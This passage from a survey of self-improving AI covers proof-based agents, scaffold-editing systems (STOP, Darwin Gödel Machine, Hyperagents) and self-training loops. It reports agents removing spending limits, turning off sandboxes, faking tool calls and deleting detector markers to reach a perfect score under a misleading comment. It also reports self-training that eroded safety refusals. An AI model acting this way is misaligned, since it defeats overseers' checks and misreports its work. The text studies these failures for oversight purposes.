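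Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that technical methods can avoid the decline. One such method, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified number. If the proof system proves a statement about $\kappa$, and $\kappa$ is greater than zero, the agent may conclude that the statement holds for $\kappa - 1$. Suppose the goal is to avoid accidents for the next $\kappa$ steps, and the successor takes over after one step. The successor will have a proof that its actions are safe for $\kappa$ steps, but the parent may conclude from this only that they are safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps. The parent checks the one step before the handover, which brings the total back to $\kappa$. It can therefore approve a successor that uses exactly the same proof system, and that successor can do the same. The guarantee covers only an unspecified finite number of steps, so it suits goals such as avoiding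 accidents for a limited period better than open-ended ones.

Giving the agent more trust than this is risky. Fallenstein and Soares discuss the procrastination paradox, in which an agent must make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. The agent reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so it can safely leave the job to the successor. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that their methods only partly resolve the underlying puzzles. They also leave open how an agent that reasons with probabilities, as any agent in the real world would have to, should approve changes to itself.

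A less ambitious approach seems better for oversight. The parent could prove only that its successor follows a rule never to act without a proof in $T$ and never to build anything that lacks this rule. This is a fact about the successor's code, so the parent doesn't need to prove that $T$ proves only true statements. People who have studied $T$ from outside can decide whether to trust it. The drawback is that no generation can adopt a stronger logic without human approval, even when it would help.

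### A faithfully preserved mistake

The other limit, which is unrelated to self-reference, is that a proof covers only what the axioms and the utility function describe. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can be false. If the designers have wrongly told the robot that there is a depot over the next hill, it may prove that driving there is best. If it then observes that there is no depot, the observation contradicts an axiom. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot could then prove that any rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these problems, since an event with a probability below 1 can fail to happen without contradicting them.

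Errors in the goal are harder to detect. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the reward whenever a certain pair of bits arrives from outside. The designers presumably intend the bits to signal good work, but the reward depends only on the bits. If the machine can prove that it could make its surroundings send them constantly, it has a proof that it should do so. Schmidhuber also points out that if repeating one action for ever earns the highest reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

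Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that whether a self-modifying agent keeps its original goal depends on how it evaluates its future. If a cleaning robot that can edit its own utility function judges the future by whatever function it will have by then, it will install one that gives the maximum score for doing nothing. If it judges by its present function but plans as though its code could never change, it has no reason to protect that function and may alter it by accident. It keeps its goal only if it judges the future by its present function and also predicts what its edits will do. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for this last type of agent.

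The Gödel machine must prove that a change to itself is good before making it. Its axioms describe its own code, and it may change its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber uses this rule to answer the worry that the machine might switch to a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards.

But "harmless" here means harmless to the goal the system already has. If that goal is wrong, the system has a reason to stop people from correcting it, just as it has a reason not to corrupt the goal itself, because either change would make it worse at pursuing its current goal. To keep the system correctable, its designers would have to put a willingness to accept correction into its utility function at the start, and they could make a mistake in doing so that the system would then preserve.

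### What cheap proofs change

Computers can now find non-trivial proofs largely without human help. Their inability to do so was an obvious objection when Schmidhuber wrote. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

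Proving properties of software also takes less work than it used to. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For comparison, *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about twenty person-years.

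Many libraries already come with a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds the library random data to see whether it crashes. Lim and colleagues explain that Anthropic and Theorem compiled each library with its harness and automatically generated the statement that the resulting program doesn't crash on any input under 64 MB. Claude wrote a proof, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked it, so people don't need to read it. A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, and Smith (2026) gives a headline count of 180 million for the whole project in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

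When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the patched version. This resembles one step of a Gödel machine, except that Claude was editing other people's software and proving a far narrower property than usefulness. Allowing patches also created an incentive to remove functionality, since the easiest way to prove that a program never crashes may be to make it do nothing. A self-editing system would have the same incentive. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every patch.

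Lim and colleagues show how a valid proof can miss a bug. In their example, a library lets other programs read a file in pieces, and its fuzz harness opens the file, reads once and closes it. A proof can establish that the harness never crashes. But if a program makes two reads of 40 bytes from a 64-byte file, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof is still valid despite this bug because the harness never reads twice. For 29 libraries, Lim and colleagues have built broader harnesses meant to cover every legitimate use, but it is harder to prove anything about these harnesses.

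Besides the statement, the proofs for the 123 libraries rely on a sound checker and on accurate models of the processor and of how Linux runs a single-threaded program. The software that runs a verified program can also have bugs. The essay *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in the runtime of the proof language Lean, which a verified compression program ran on. Some of these gaps are narrowing. The library proofs are for RISC-V processors, but Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof that covers a whole Linux program on the far more widely used x86 design.

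In self-improving agents, the most promising use of easily produced proofs is to check the scaffold. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalise the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They caution that finding bugs this way does not yet establish that the code is correct, and that the hard part is now deciding what to prove.

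An overseer can limit what must be proved. Before an agent adopts an edit to its own scaffold, the overseer could require a proof, verified by a checker outside the agent's reach, that the new code still cannot write to the acceptance test, still logs every change and still halts on command. Ordinary tests can estimate whether the edit is an improvement, so that needs no proof. Löb's theorem does not block these proofs, because they concern the code and not whether the agent's own logic is sound. The engineering would still be difficult, because each edit would need a new proof and agents typically run several processes at once and communicate over networks, which the models behind the library proofs do not cover.

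### Proving things about code and about a trained model

A trained model also runs as a program, and engineers could in principle prove that this program does the specified arithmetic and never reads outside its memory. But the same proof would hold for any set of weights of the same size, good or bad, so engineers could learn nothing from it about how a particular model behaves.

The library proofs cover every input under 64 MB, of which there are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$, so the number of possible inputs is not the main obstacle. The proofs can cover them all because code has loops, conditions and size limits that a proof can treat in general terms. Nobody has found comparable structure in the weights of a large model. A proof also needs an exact statement to establish. "Never reads past the end of this file" can be written in logic, but nobody knows how to write "does not mislead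 its supervisors" that way.

Proof is therefore most useful when a self-improvement loop changes ordinary code. When the loop retrains a model's weights, people can still prove properties of the software around the model, such as that no output reaches the internet until a person approves it. But that proof doesn't rule out the model persuading the person to approve.

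## Agents that rewrite their own code and instructions

An agent can improve while its model's weights stay fixed if the scaffold around the model changes. The model still writes the code and makes the decisions. Such an agent makes an edit, runs a benchmark and records the score, rather than first proving that the edit is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that nobody can prove in advance that even an obvious change, such as adding a tool for running tests, will help an agent, because the effect depends on the model's training and on the task.

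### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, was an early system of this kind. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can take itself as input:

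$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

Here $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds and $L$ is the language model, which never changes. The function $\hat{u}$ scores an improver by the average quality of the code it produces on a set of practice tasks.

With GPT-4 as the model, scores on the practice task rose over the first three rounds. One improved version also beat the original on five new tasks. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, the score rose from 21 to 75 per cent. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, performance fell from round to round, so this sort of loop seems to need a model already good enough to edit its own scaffold. Zelikman and colleagues do not call STOP full RSI, because the model stays the same.

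The first improver contained written limits, for example on how many times it could call the model. GPT-4 often left these out of later versions for the sake of "simplification". Versions that ignored the limits scored better, so the loop tended to select them. One proposed version included code to create a new copy of the model object with a larger budget. In response, the researchers moved the limits from the improver into the scoring function.

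In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 revisions of an improver that ran its candidate programs in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain damage. It turned off the sandbox in 0.42 per cent of the revisions, usually with a comment about efficiency. An explicit warning did not lower the rate.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of coding agents. At first the archive holds a single simple agent, with a fixed model, one prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool that can view or overwrite whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

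1. The system chooses a parent from the archive. An agent's chances rise with its score and fall with the number of working children it already has, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
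4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it no longer runs or can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it joins the archive and attempts 50 more tasks, and the strongest agents go on to a longer test.

The new agent does not have to be better than its parent. Zhang and colleagues want the archive to keep odd or weak agents because their descendants may be better, and the ancestry of their best agent includes two versions that scored below their own parents. This makes the acceptance test unusually lenient from an overseer's point of view, because any agent that can still edit code may become a parent, including one with a fault that the benchmark doesn't measure.

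Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the edits. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, the score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent scored higher, at 38.0 per cent, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, so that score probably overstates its ability.

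The edits behind these gains were sensible software engineering. They let the agent view a few lines of a file at a time, replace one piece of text instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at each task, with a model picking the best. Some of the gains carried over to other tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

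Two control experiments suggest that letting improved agents do the editing and keeping the archive both help. In one, the original agent made all the edits, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, and a bad edit made later improvement harder.

### A perfect score without the fix

Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up tool use when its input became very long. In one log, it wrote a command to run some tests and then a report that all six had passed, without running anything. The benchmark runs its own tests, so this earned no points, but anyone relying on the log would have thought the patch worked.

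The researchers then used the DGM to try to fix the problem. The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever it made a real tool call. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn one point for avoiding imitations and another for actually using tools, and its score was the average across the tasks.

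Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 by legitimate means, which included removing invented tool calls from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits by deleting the code that wrote the markers, against its instructions not to change them. Without the markers, the detector found no invented tool calls, although the model continued to produce them.

The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agent could see that code. But the hidden test relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. Blocking the agent's access to the acceptance test is therefore not enough if the agent can still edit the logs that the test uses.

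The edit is only a few lines long, and a reviewer who knew how the detector worked could see the problem at once. Other reviewers might have missed it, because the agent described the change in a code comment as a switch to a structured format, which looks like routine tidying. A case in STOP was much easier to catch. A flaw in one of its scoring functions let a program receive an impossible accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent by returning answers in an unexpected shape.

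### Letting the agent edit its improvement procedure

In the DGM, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's failures into instructions for the next edit, and the agent cannot change it. This works for coding because an agent that gets better at fixing programs also gets better at fixing itself, but getting better at poetry doesn't improve an agent's ability to fix itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two agents in one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent edits the whole program, including itself, so part of the formal account's updater $U$ can now change.

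The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code, along with the earlier results and the number of rounds left. People still determine the model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parent agents.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two jobs besides coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, which define what a simulated four-legged robot learns to do. The agents practised making the robot walk forward, and in the final test they had to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median test scores from five runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

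| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM that people tailored to each job | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

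The starting agent's score of 0.0 makes the gains in paper review look larger than they are. It scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, which a programmer could probably have fixed in minutes. The tailored DGM is the most informative comparison. Hyperagents had higher medians on both jobs, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can do the tailoring people used to do, but not that it does it better than they did. On coding, Hyperagents roughly matched the original DGM, rising from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark.

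Another experiment tested whether the meta agent had learned something general. The researchers took agents from the earlier runs, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader for Olympiad-level mathematics, a task they had never done. The best graders scored 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, only the task agent 0.100, and neither 0.0. Nearly all the benefit came from the improvement procedure, which is the part that makes earlier safety checks out of date when it is revised.

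The benefit may have been mostly a head start. When the researchers let all the agents keep evolving for 200 rounds, the transferred agents reached 0.640 and agents starting from nothing reached 0.610, again not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Liu and colleagues say of the whole field that a series of better agents does not show that the system has become better at producing them.

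Some of the meta agent's inventions could help an overseer. Without being told to, it built a tracker that recorded scores across generations and a memory file that explained what had worked. It once found that the paper reviewer was accepting 99 per cent of papers and was right only 49 per cent of the time as a result. A correction raised the reviewer's accuracy to 63 per cent. People can read these notes, though an agent's explanation of its own edit may be wrong.

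The researchers also let the agent rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Its rules averaged 0.491 across the two jobs, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences was significant, so keeping the rule under human control did not measurably reduce performance.

### The case for readable edits

Every lasting change in the DGM and Hyperagents is a change to text, so people can compare an agent with its parent line by line and restore an earlier version. The DGM's archive records each agent's parent, and the Hyperagents logs include every prompt, tool call, code change, failure and score. Zhang and colleagues reported no harmful or malicious behaviour in the DGM's agents, and others can check the records.

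Text is also easy to check automatically. Zelikman and colleagues found the revisions of STOP that turned off the sandbox just by searching 10,000 programs for two short strings. A more capable model might disguise the change better, but its designers could make the search more thorough.

These advantages depend on the agent saving its changes where people can see them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which modifies itself by monkey patching, or replacing parts of a program while it is running. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task. Someone who compared only the saved files from before and after could miss such changes, so a logger outside the agent would have to record them.

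### Where readability falls short

The DGM produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or roughly six a day, and one person could read that many edits. Other loops can move much faster. In one Hyperagents run, the meta agent recorded that generation 66 had gone badly and wrote down a remedy less than three minutes later. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such systems may eventually change faster than people can audit or interpret them.

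A team could save time by reviewing only the agent it plans to use, but this is reasonable only if a sandbox contains all the others. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a correct final program does not show that the generations before it ran safely. An earlier version could have deleted files or leaked data while it was running, even if a later edit removed the fault.

People also can't tell from reading an edit how the model will respond to it. In the same Hyperagents run, generation 64 accepted 53 per cent of papers and was right 61 per cent of the time. Two generations later, the agent accepted 94 per cent and was right 52 per cent of the time. In its notes, the meta agent attributed this to phrases in the prompt such as "critical yet fair". Most people would have approved that wording, and probably no one could have predicted its effect without running the agent.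 The DGM also produced several versions of a more precise editing tool. All were meant to do the same job, but Zhang and colleagues report that their performance could differ greatly.

Readability is thus more useful for tracing a fault than for predicting one. Once the paper reviewer had started accepting nearly everything, someone could compare the prompts, find the new phrases and test them one at a time. But a person or a test has to detect the fault first.

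A fault can also outlast its cause, as the insecure coding habits did in the Roesner and Kohno experiment that Pu and colleagues describe. The loop does not specifically select against a habit that does not lower the score, but it does select against a safety rule that limits the score, as happened with STOP's spending limits. Without outside checks, a scaffold could therefore accumulate harmful instructions that do not lower its score and lose protective ones that do.

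Restoring an old version solves this only if the old version was clean. In an archive, a faulty agent may already have many descendants. The family tree identifies them, but a Hyperagents meta agent can access the entire archive and could copy a bad idea from another branch. An engineer who deleted the faulty agent and all its descendants would miss that copy.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) identifies another problem with archives, which is that stored scores go out of date when a team tightens its safety rules. An old agent that breaks the new rules keeps its high score and can still become a parent, so the team has to retest the archive. The paper also recommends that no edit give an agent wider access to files or networks than its parent had. It distinguishes safeguards that prevent tampering from those that only detect it. If the operating system makes the scoring code and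 logs read-only, the agent cannot alter them directly, whereas a record of where each saved memory came from mainly helps people find a bad memory afterwards.

### How far a scaffold can improve around a fixed model

A fixed model should also help oversight by limiting how capable the agent can become. Zhang and colleagues accept that the DGM has this limit. Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred rounds, though this may be because the tasks and scoring never changed.

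The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) expects such loops to level off quickly. Redesigning a scaffold may take only seconds, but scaffolds are a tiny part of what makes AI research more productive. He thinks an agent that kept redesigning its scaffold around the same model might make some gains but would be very unlikely to take off. Ord offers no measurements to support this judgment.

Some evidence supports him. Chen and colleagues report that on the benchmark SkillsBench, skills written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by models made no measurable difference. They also discuss a comparison of 34 ways to use more computing power on an answer, such as making several attempts or having models debate. The largest gain was 7.1 points, at about twenty times the cost. The DGM also makes several attempts, so part of its improvement may have come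 from using more computing power on each task. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of the progress so far comes from better engineering, not recursion.

On the other hand, the limit can be far above the starting point. Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one that had made the edits, into both the original scaffold and the best evolved one. It solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with the original and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one. OpenAI's o3-mini improved less, from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. Testing a model in a simple scaffold can therefore badly underestimate what it can do, and Zelikman and colleagues give this as a reason for studying self-improving scaffolds.

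The result also shows that the limit changes when the model does. An evolved scaffold can keep many of its gains with a new model, so replacing the model could suddenly make an agent much more capable without any edits to its code. An overseer who relies on the fixed model as a safeguard has to control model upgrades as well as the agent's own edits.

Scaffolds may also become less important. In the forum discussion *thoughts on sharing information about language model*, one contributor expected developers to train models end to end, so that work now split into readable steps would happen inside the model. Zhang and colleagues agree that newer models need simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but they argue that models cannot absorb everything and that harder tasks will still need advanced tools, external memory and separate checks. If the contributor is right, a growing share of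 each improvement will be in the weights, where people cannot read it.

The DGM's designers also hope to let future versions rewrite their own training scripts and so update the model. That would remove the limit that a fixed model imposes, but people could no longer read everything that had changed.

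## Models that train on data and rewards they produce themselves

A model that trains itself stores each improvement in its weights. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of self-improvement as an automated loop that uses the model's earlier output to train it further. People don't label data or correct the model's answers while the loop runs, but the loop may use outside tools, such as a program that checks answers.

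### One round of R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained models on maths problems without any human-written problems or answers. Their system starts with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. Each round goes as follows:

1. The Challenger writes problems and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct, whether or not it is.
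2. Each problem earns a reward that depends on how divided the Solver's answers are, minus a penalty if it resembles other problems in the batch. Training then adjusts the Challenger's weights so that it writes more problems of the kind that earned high rewards.
3. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 new problems. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree with the most common one.
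4. The Solver practises on these problems. An answer earns 1 if it matches the earlier majority and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

The reward in step 2, before the penalty, is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. If five match, the problem earns 1. If eight match it earns 0.4, and if all ten match it earns nothing. The aim is to find problems at the edge of the Solver's ability, where it has most to learn.

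Nothing in this loop checks whether an answer is correct. Suppose most of the Solver's answers to a problem contain the same mistake, and during practice one attempt in five is correct. The correct attempt earns a reward of 0 and the mistaken ones earn 1, so training makes the correct answer less likely.

### Where the gains stop

Huang and colleagues ran four rounds on Qwen3 models of three sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion weights. The table gives average scores on maths benchmarks. The last row shows how many of the 4-billion-weight model's majority answers were correct, as judged by Google's Gemini model.

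| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion weights | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion weights | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Correct majority answers (4 billion) | – | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. By the third round, about half of the answers the largest model trained on were wrong, but its benchmark score was still rising. (A smaller sample judged by GPT-4o was 63 per cent correct.) Someone watching only the benchmark would have had no warning before the score fell in round 4.

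Wrong answers don't fully explain the decline. The smallest model began to get worse when 70.6 per cent of its majority answers were still correct, while the largest kept improving with a much lower share of correct answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that another cause may be model collapse, in which a model that trains on its own output loses variety and amplifies its own biases.

Later measurements support this. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, reran R-Zero and found that a score for the variety of word pairs in its problems fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. The score later recovered only because the problems had become extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes how rewarding majority answers can cause this narrowing. Each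 round makes unusual answers rarer, including correct ones, so the next round has fewer alternatives.

*AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) is the best-known demonstration of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next generation on its output, and repeated the process, without trying to improve the models. Later generations predicted real text less well, but the decline was much smaller when each generation also trained on 10 per cent of the original text.

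### Letting a computer check the answers

One remedy is to replace the majority vote with a reliable check. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both sets and solves programming tasks. It writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. Depending on the task, the model then predicts the output, finds an input that would produce it, or reconstructs a program from examples. Python checks each answer, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if it is the model's most common one.

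Larger models gained more on coding and maths benchmarks. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. On tasks like those they had practised, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest levelled off. The method works only where a computer can check the answer. Zhao and colleagues exclude programs whose output varies from run to run, because these would be harder to check.

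Training can collapse even when the reward is correct. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Lin in which a model practised writing code and earned rewards only for verified solutions. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Standard penalties for moving too far from the earlier model did not prevent this. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should expect collapse by default and design against it.

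### A model that writes its own study notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL, in which a model writes the training material for its own next update. They call this material a self-edit. In their main experiment, the model had to absorb the facts in a short passage so that it could answer questions without seeing the passage again. Each round had four steps:

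1. The model read 50 passages and wrote five sets of notes on each, listing statements that follow from the text.
2. For each set of notes, the system fine-tuned a temporary version of the model.
3. Each temporary version answered questions about the passage, and the system compared its answers with reference answers.
4. For each passage, the system picked the notes that had produced the best score and trained the original model to write notes more like them.

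So each round improves how the model writes notes, and the temporary versions only test them. On new passages, the model answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 39.7 per cent after also training on notes it had written before any SEAL rounds. After two rounds, it answered 47.0 per cent correctly, slightly better than with notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. Further rounds added little. The benefit was also smaller when the model learned from 200 passages at once. It then answered 43.8 per cent correctly, compared with 41.0 per cent using the notes written before any rounds.

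In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, the model also chose training settings such as the learning rate. After SEAL training, 72.5 per cent of its self-edits led to a correct solution, up from 20 per cent. The researchers tested the model on only eight puzzles, which they had selected because it could solve them with the right settings.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but that SEAL limits self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. People also fixed the rules that train both copies in R-Zero. The models in both systems influence how they learn, but they can't rewrite the training procedure, so neither system is full RSI.

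SEAL's test questions also come from outside the model, which limits how far training can reinforce the model's own errors. But the model can therefore learn only from passages that come with questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write the questions too, so that it could train on far more text, but this would remove the outside check.

### What people can't see in a weight update

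People can read R-Zero's problems and SEAL's notes. A reviewer could compare every note with its source passage and remove the false ones. But the reviewer still wouldn't know what else the model learned from the remaining notes, because comparing the old and new weights shows only that many numbers changed slightly. Researchers can partly interpret a model's internal activity and read its chain of thought, but neither method fully describes what an update did.

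The effects are also hard to confine, because a model uses the same weights for different tasks. Zweiger and colleagues had a model learn one passage after another and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell, although none of the later updates concerned them. Side effects can go well beyond forgetting. Pu and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code sometimes led to undesirable answers on other subjects, which tests of its code alone would have missed.

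Reviewers therefore have to find side effects by testing for them. They can easily check for a problem someone has already thought of, such as a maths model that no longer refuses to help make a weapon, but a change nobody has imagined is much harder to look for.

### Undoing an update

Suppose a harmful habit enters a model's weights in round 3 and its developers notice after round 10. They can't delete the habit as they could delete a bad instruction from a prompt. If they restore the copy from the end of round 2, they lose eight rounds of improvement. They could instead train the current model to stop, but this further weight update would have side effects of its own, and the habit might disappear only in the situations they test.

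Small updates can be easier to reverse. SEAL uses LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Engineers can remove the additional weights if they have stored them separately, but this no longer cleanly reverses the update once later training has built on it.

Restoring the model may not be enough, because other parts of the loop have changed with it. In R-Zero, the Challenger has learned to write problems for the faulty Solver, so engineers would have to restore both. Absolute Zero saves the tasks its model writes and gives the model some of them as examples for writing new ones, so tasks from the faulty period could influence the restored model unless somebody removes them. A usable backup has to include the weights, the stored data and the state of any other model in the loop, all from the same moment.

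### Self-training and safety

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes in a harmful direction nobody intended. They tested Absolute Zero models with 7 and 14 billion weights on standard sets of harmful requests before and after self-training. Every model responded less safely afterwards. They then repeated the training themselves on two 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps, testing safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually over the run.

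The evidence is direct because these models were improving themselves. However, they started as base models, which have not had the usual final training in how to treat harmful requests, so we can learn little from them about how well deliberate safety training would survive. Shao and colleagues also tested AgentGen, which creates practice environments and planning tasks for an agent to train on. This test is more useful here because AgentGen started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had received safety training, and its safety score also fell.

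The change was clearest in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks like those it recently failed. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

The Absolute Zero result also shows that a reliable check can protect the skill it measures without keeping a model safe. Python verified the answers during that training, and the models became better programmers but less safe. Nothing in the training loop rewarded them for refusing harmful requests.

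Safety can also decline while the weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent save lessons from its own work for three rounds, and its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. But deleting the saved lessons restores the original agent.

### Is self-made data worse than other data?

Training can weaken a model's safety even when people choose harmless data. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Qi and colleagues on GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. After one pass through benign data, both models complied more often with 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. Neither model was improving itself, but the finding matters for self-training because a self-training loop updates the weights repeatedly. It also means Shao and colleagues' before-and-after comparisons can't show that self-made data is especially harmful, since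 ordinary training might have done similar damage.

In a more controlled comparison, which Pu and colleagues attribute to Wang and colleagues, researchers studied political bias in news text. They started with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and updated it three times, using either real articles or an equal amount of model-generated ones. Bias grew more with the generated articles. Wyllie and colleagues ran a similar process on images of faces for ten generations and found that accuracy gaps between demographic groups widened. Both experiments repeatedly trained models on generated data, but neither experiment aimed to improve the models, so they are only analogous to self-improvement.

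Data that a model generates can also carry traits that nobody can see in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any output that broke the required number format and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

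This was one transfer between two models, with no loop and no improvement. But the transfer worked because the two models had the same origin, and in self-training the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it normally do too. If a model acquires a bad disposition in one round, its apparently harmless maths problems might help to pass it on to the next, and reading the problems would not reveal this. Nobody has shown this happening in R-Zero or Absolute Zero.

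### Human data and safety retraining

A small amount of human data can make self-play much more stable. Yu and colleagues modified R-Zero so that the Challenger saw up to five human-written examples whenever it wrote a problem, and the Solver trained on both human and generated examples. The human examples came from a pool of roughly 2,300 or 11,600 questions, which was 1 or 5 per cent of a larger dataset of 232,000. An 8-billion-parameter model's average score on nine maths and reasoning benchmarks rose from 49.9 to 53.7 with ordinary R-Zero, to 55.1 with the smaller pool and to 56.7 with the larger. With the human examples, the variety and length of the generated problems stayed steady.

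The human examples also let developers steer the loop, because examples from a given subject usually improved the model most in that subject. Developers could redirect its learning by changing a few thousand questions, without needing to understand its weights. But the Solver trained for only 100 steps, and Yu and colleagues measured ability, not safety. A model might keep writing varied maths problems while becoming less willing to refuse harmful requests.

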